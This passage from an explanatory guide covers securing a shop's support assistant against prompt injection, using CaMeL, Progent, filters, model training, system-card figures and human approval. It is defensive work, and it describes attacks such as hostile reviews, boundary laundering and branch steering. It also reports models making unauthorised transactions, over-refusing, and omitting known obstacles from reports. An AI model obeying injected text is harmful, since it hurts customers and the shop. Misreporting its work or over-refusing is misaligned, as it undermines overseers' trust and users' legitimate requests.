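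3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns a date.
4. The interpreter labels the date with where it came from and who may read it. These labels are called capabilities.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the shop's policies, which are small functions that check the labels and allow or refuse the call.

If someone has planted an instruction in the courier's message to send all of the shop's orders to an outside address, the quarantined model may well try to comply. But the program has no step that fetches other orders and the model can't add one, so it can only return a wrong date. A policy can also require the recipient's address to come from the shop's customer records, which stops an address in the message from replacing James Li's.

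#### Test results and cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. The tasks came from AgentDojo and covered office work, banking, Slack and travel. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it.

Most of that improvement came from two older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model. So for a current model, the case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on the measured drop.

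On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In a shop, it might plan to look up a parcel and report the date, but have no step for a parcel that the courier has returned to the warehouse. An ordinary assistant would read the result and try something else.

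Some plans also used the wrong data. When an agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned records for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. In the same way, a shop's assistant might report on the wrong one of James Li's four orders.

#### What gets past it

The remaining 0.2% of attacks all worked the same way. One agent correctly handled hostile text as data, but then included it in its instructions to a second agent, which treated it as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and an interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instructions. No attacks succeeded against it, and it lowered the two strongest models' scores on AssetOpsBench by less than one further point.

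An attacker can also influence which of a plan's existing steps the assistant takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. Suppose the plan is to send a free replacement if the parcel is lost and give the tracking number if it isn't, and the quarantined model reads a delivery note to decide which applies. Someone who can write that note can get a free replacement, even though every step follows the plan. The shop could prevent this by taking the parcel's status from the courier's own system instead of from free text.

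The labels also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how such labels should follow data through a program. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it also identified a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted data decided which branch produced it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so its guarantee holds fully for the design but only partly for the current code.

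CaMeLoT adds a check before any tool runs. It translates the whole plan into a map of possible steps and tests that map against the shop's rules. One of its rules forbids sending money if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. Rules can also require that something eventually happens, which CaMeL's checks on single calls can't express. For example, a shop could require every refused refund to end with a reason or a hand-over to staff. If a plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets an example of the violation and tries again. For programs with loops, the check includes paths the program would never take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

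For order support, CaMeL's largest limitation is that it assumes the user is trustworthy. That holds for the support worker in the example but not for a stranger in the shop's public chat, whose message the privileged model would take as the task to plan. CaMeL can protect James Li from a hostile review and staff from a hostile order note, but the shop still needs the refund checks to protect itself from customers.

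### Progent and programmable permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary assistant, which reads results and decides what to do next, and puts a checkpoint between it and its tools. The checkpoint holds a list of rules about tool names and inputs. A rule might allow the order-lookup tool only for the four order numbers on James Li's account. Code compares every call with the list and blocks anything that no rule allows. After a block, the model gets an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

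People can write these rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request. Suppose a support worker asks the assistant to answer James Li's latest email. The first rules allow the assistant only to read that email. The email is about a late parcel, so the rule-writing model proposes adding the order lookup, and later proposes restricting the lookup to one order number.

An attacker could try to influence those proposals through the email. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set under the new ones, the change takes effect automatically only when:

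**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

A rule change passes if the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't, as when the lookup is restricted to one order. Adding the lookup in the first place requires someone's approval, or the shop can set Progent to refuse all such additions.

With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of updates to the rules needed approval. The tests approved every proposed addition to the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. The initial rules alone, without updates, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and human review of the rules lowered it to 0%.

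Rules about tool inputs also worked better than removing whole tools. A defence that selected a set of tools for each task stopped fewer attacks and prevented more tasks from being completed, because it could only allow or block a whole tool. Similarly, a shop can either switch off the assistant's refund tool or restrict it to eligible orders.

The published figures don't show whether Progent or CaMeL is better because the two teams used different models and tasks, though Progent appears to add much less overhead. *Progent* also assumes an honest user. If a model drafts the rules from a fraudster's request for a refund, it will allow the refund tool. A shop would have to rely instead on Progent's "generic policies", which are fixed rules that apply to every conversation and that the drafted rules can't loosen.

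*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes two other weaknesses. Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an attack that works through the text of a reply, and its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules. The first weakness matters in order support because the assistant can make a false promise, or leak an address already in the conversation, without another tool call.

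Shops may eventually be able to buy more of these controls ready-made. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on an agent while it runs. The announcement includes no test results.

### What narrowing can't stop

James Li could falsely claim that his chair arrived with a broken leg. He owns the order, the return window is open, the amount is right and the money goes back to his gift card. Every check passes because the shop's records don't show the chair's condition on arrival. The shop can ask for the chair back before refunding him, use the courier's delivery scan when a customer claims that nothing arrived, and limit how often one account can make such claims. It can't write code to check whether the leg is broken, and human support staff have the same difficulty.

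An indirect injection can also make the assistant misuse permissions that the customer really has. For example, if James Li asks about cushions and a hostile review makes the assistant cancel his undispatched order, the code will allow the cancellation because the session and the order are both his.

The shop can reduce this risk by using separate assistants to read reviews and change orders. The first answers product questions and reads reviews but has no order tools. The second handles orders and never reads reviews. If James Li moves from the first to the second, the software should pass on only his customer number and the option he chose from a menu. A summary written by the first assistant could include instructions from the review, as in boundary laundering.

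This arrangement causes little inconvenience when customers ask about products and orders separately. It is more awkward when someone wants to exchange a chair for whichever model reviewers found more comfortable. The customer could still get the recommendation from one assistant and then select the replacement on an ordinary product page.

### Do limits just move work to staff?

The shop bought the assistant to reduce staff work, and some limits send more of that work back than others. Checks that stop a customer from seeing a stranger's order or getting a refund larger than the price should create almost no extra work, because an honest customer has no reason to ask for either. A cap on the value of refunds creates more, because it sends honest customers' requests to staff every day.

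The assistant can also refuse a request without transferring the customer to staff. The retail rules in τ²-Bench require the assistant to deny requests that break the shop's policy. The version in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reserves transfers for requests that the assistant's actions can't cover. If the return window has closed, the assistant can explain that and tell the customer how to appeal. In the *LedgerAgent* example, the customer accepted the permitted payment method, and staff didn't have to step in.

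The level of a cap matters a lot, as some invented figures show. Suppose a shop gets 500 refund requests a month, and each one handed to staff takes six minutes at £20 an hour, or £2. If 10% of requests exceed a £100 cap, staff handle 50 of them in five hours, which costs £100. Stopping one fraudulent £150 refund would cover that, provided the staff member recognises the fraud. If the shop sets the cap at £30 and 80% of requests exceed it, staff handle 400 in 40 hours at a cost of £800 and most customers wait longer, so the manager's objection is a good one at that level.

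CaMeL would be harder to justify on these terms. Suppose a shop had 10,000 conversations a month and its task completion rate fell by 13.4 percentage points, as it did for the strongest models on industrial maintenance. Staff would get about 1,340 more cases, or 134 hours of work. Order questions may be simpler and the loss smaller. Still, the design makes more sense for an internal assistant that reads emails and can search every customer's orders than for a public chat that mostly gives out tracking numbers.

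A shop can test its refund checks on last month's refunds and count how many honest requests they would have stopped. If one rule would have stopped many, the shop can adjust it before switching it on and leave the ownership and payment checks as they are.

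## How much do filters, model training and human approval add?

Narrow permissions can't stop a hostile review from getting James Li's order cancelled, or an injection from getting the assistant to make a false promise. In these cases the shop has to make the model less likely to obey an attacker, or have a person check the action before it happens.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program that checks text entering or leaving the model and blocks or flags anything suspicious. The simplest filters search for known phrases. Others use a classifier, a model trained on examples of hostile and ordinary text, to score each passage. The developer sets the score at which the filter acts.

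A filter on the chat window checks only what customers type, so it misses the many attacks that reach the model through tool results. When James Li asks whether a chair comes with cushions, the filter correctly passes his question. The model then calls a product tool, and the application's code adds a hostile review to the model's input. To catch the review, the shop needs a filter between its tools and the model that checks every result, including order notes, emails and help pages.

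A filter on outgoing replies can work wherever the attack came from, because it looks for the attack's result, such as another customer's address or a link to an unknown site. But the assistant may have issued a refund before it writes the reply, so tool calls also need a check before they run. The filter also makes the customer wait a little longer, since it has to check each reply before the chat window shows it.

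David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. These filters also block honest people. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, it's flat 14" is correcting an address, and another may paste a suspicious email containing a real attack to ask whether the shop sent it.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, controls where information can flow.

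Safeguards around the model reduced successful attacks in Anthropic's tests. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent (an assistant that operates a web browser) running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. It also reports a much smaller benefit in an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The models and interfaces differed, so repeated attempts may not explain the whole gap between the two results. The figures cover Anthropic's safeguards as a package, so the contribution of filters alone is unclear.

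#### False alarms

The cost to honest customers depends on how rare attacks are. If h is the share of conversations that are hostile, d is the share of hostile ones the filter catches, and f is the share of honest ones it flags by mistake, then:

**share of alarms that are real = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)**

Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations a month, and its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. If 1,000 conversations are hostile, the filter raises about 950 real alarms and 90 false ones. If only 10 are hostile, it raises about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten flagged customers have done nothing wrong. Few shops know how many of their conversations are hostile.

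A shop can make false alarms less disruptive by limiting what happens after an alarm. The software could switch off the tools that change anything and offer a transfer to staff, instead of ending the chat. An honest customer who only wanted a tracking number would then notice nothing.

### Training the model to resist

Developers also train the model itself, partly to follow an instruction hierarchy in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools has no authority to instruct the model. The developer gives the model examples in which instructions from these sources conflict and rewards it for following the right one. A model with this training should keep writing dates in ordinary figures even if a customer adds a fake management notice telling it to use Roman numerals.

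People can't write enough attacks by hand to train a model thoroughly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its models. OpenAI uses the attacker's output to train new models to resist hostile instructions while still completing the legitimate task. Completing the task matters because a model could resist every injection by refusing to read reviews or emails.

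The hierarchy helps only if the shop's software labels text correctly. Seven of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied passed product reviews to the model as the shop's own instructions, so a model trained to follow the shop's instructions will tend to follow any instructions in the reviews too. The hierarchy also does little to stop a customer who lies about a broken chair, because the customer's request doesn't conflict with any instruction.

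Safety training can make a model refuse legitimate requests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly refused more requests in coding tests related to cybersecurity. It isn't clear that the injection training caused this, and security work is very different from handling furniture returns. A shop could check for this problem by replaying past conversations with honest customers through a new model and counting the refusals.

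### What the system cards report

Developers publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks in OpenAI's own test, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

The other test came from Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. The attackers' goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments. Given 15 attempts at a scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

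Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between OpenAI's 0.21% failure rate and Gray Swan's 8.5%, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would have about a 3% chance of at least one success. The rest may reflect who wrote the attacks. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that Astra trained against, while Gray Swan collects attacks from a large community of human testers.

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from October for GPT-6 Sol, a sister model of Astra.

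Gray Swan launched its own tracker in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best and an open model from Nvidia did worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21%, averaged per query | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
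| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% | OpenAI, according to Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic, according to Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% within 15 attacks | Gray Swan, according to iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% within 15 attacks | Gray Swan, according to iAfrica |

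Small differences between rows mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's, although both used Gray Swan's benchmark, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. The order of models can also change between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's own test, but Anthropic's card, as quoted by Schneier, puts Sol ahead of the other GPT-5.6 models.

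The large differences in the tracker's results, which range from 2.3% to 94.3%, do matter. A shop that buys a ready-made assistant may not know which model runs it, so it should ask the supplier, and ask again after each upgrade.

System card figures are also self-reported by developers, who choose which tests to publish and have a commercial interest in the results. Gray Swan's tracker is more independent, since Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes. However, it also does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia ranked last on injection, which suggests that the partnership didn't get it favorable treatment.

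### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look much better against a fixed list of attacks than against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences, including filters and special training. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

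In 2026, the attack program ASPIRE similarly succeeded against a newer model that older attack programs almost never beat. A supplier's claim that its filter blocks 99% of attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also says whether the attackers could see what failed and try again.

Developers have responded by using adaptive attackers themselves, such as GPT-Red. PYMNTS also reports that Anthropic measured a 1% attack success rate for an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques, and treats that rate as a meaningful remaining risk. Adaptive attackers are better tests than fixed lists of attacks, but one built by a developer may still miss attacks that outsiders think of. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

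Resistance can also get worse from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusals after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but a shop still has reason to rerun its own attack tests before switching models.

### Can anyone prevent it completely?

David C argues that filters, training and labels can make a model less likely to confuse instructions with data, but can't create the boundary between the two that stopped SQL injection. He concludes that companies should manage prompt injection as a permanent risk and be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also notes that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins had pushed developers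 towards safer defaults, and fears that companies adding language models to most of their software will repeat that decade.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the strongest opposing evidence. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in any of 129 test scenarios. If developers can reduce the attack success rate to zero without separating instructions from data, the lack of separation may matter less than David C thinks.

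But the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n when n independent trials, here 129, produce no successes. That limit assumes the scenarios resemble what attackers will try, and attackers look for cases that nobody tested. On Gray Swan's broader benchmark, the same model had a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, with its safeguards, so a shop that connects Opus 5 to its own tools can't assume the same protection.

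The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. David C wants a guarantee like the one developers have for SQL injection, which testing can't provide. A shop may accept a low rate of successful attacks if each one does little harm. A 0.2% success rate is probably good enough for an assistant that can refund one £60 order, but it would be alarming for one that can change the email address on any account.

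### Human approval

A person can refuse an action that the model has already selected. Approval is worth the delay when the action is hard to reverse, costs a lot, or sends money or goods somewhere new. The choice of approver also matters, because a dishonest customer will confirm their own refund.

| Action | Who should approve it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a parcel | Nobody | Code already limits it to the customer's own orders |
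| Cancel an undispatched order | The customer | They would notice a cancellation they hadn't requested |
| Refund above the shop's cap | Staff | The customer may be the attacker |
| Refund to a new card or gift card | Staff | A thief could spend it |
| Free replacement to a different address | Staff | The real customer might never notice |
| Change an account's email address | Staff, after a new identity check | It can give away the whole account |

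Code has to enforce the approval, because a model told to ask first may still act without asking. OpenAI's Astra card reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, run with and without a written policy on when to ask the user first. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The tasks were deliberately difficult and didn't test prompt injection.

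The refund function should run only after the customer clicks an approval button that code displays. If the customer types "yes" in the chat instead, the model has to interpret it, and an injection could make the model treat some other message as consent. The approval should also cover only the exact amount, order and destination on the screen, so that the model can't get approval for one refund and then request a different one.

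#### What the approver sees

Staff deciding on a refund need to see the amount, the destination, the order's status, the customer's recent refunds and the reason the request needs approval. The screen should clearly flag a new payment method or address. All of this should come from the shop's records, because the message shown to approvers can mislead them.

The model's own summary is a poor substitute for the records even without an attack. In the simulated shop, the assistant gave the wrong order status when it handed over a customer. According to thezvi's quotations from OpenAI's card, the GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An approver might therefore never learn that a check had failed earlier in the conversation. The screen can still include the summary if staff can tell it apart from the records.

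#### Volume, habit and delay

Human approval becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. At the £30 cap in the earlier example, staff would handle 400 refund requests a month. If four of them are fraudulent, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time and rarely hears about the mistakes. Staff would probably stop reading carefully under those conditions, especially with customers waiting. An attacker could also make the queue longer on purpose.

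The shop can limit how many requests staff must approve by letting code decide the routine cases. It can also check whether the approvals still work by adding a few test requests that staff should reject and counting how many they approve. If staff approve most of the test requests, requiring more approvals will probably make matters worse.

Human approval makes honest customers wait. If someone cancels at midnight, the warehouse may dispatch the parcel before staff arrive in the morning, so cancellations are better handled by customer confirmation and checks in code. A few hours' wait does less harm when the request is for a large refund.

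The assistant can keep working while it waits for an answer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI's guidance also recommends that the model check before taking irreversible actions and otherwise make reasonable, reversible assumptions. A shop could apply the same rule and define in code which actions count as irreversible.

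### Combining them with narrow permissions

Filters and training reduce how often attacks succeed, and permissions limit what each success costs, so their effects multiply. If a better model cut the invented shop's success rate from 2% to 0.2%, the monthly exposure would fall to £6,000 with wide refund access and to £120 with narrow access.

The layers' failure rates can be multiplied in the same way only if the layers fail independently. In that case, a model that fails 2% of the time behind a filter that misses 5% of attacks would let through only 0.1%. But a filter built on a language model may well misread the same passages that fool the assistant, and an attacker who adapts will look for text that gets past both. A limit in the refund function doesn't depend on how the model or the filter interprets the text, so it still works when both have failed.

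Permissions need the other defences too, for cases such as James Li's cancelled order, where every check in code would pass.

The checks can also help staff find attacks that the filters miss. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. An object-level check blocks a request for a stranger's order and leaves a record of the failure, so staff can investigate the account before the attacker finds something that works. If the assistant has wide access instead, the request succeeds and looks like any other lookup in the log.
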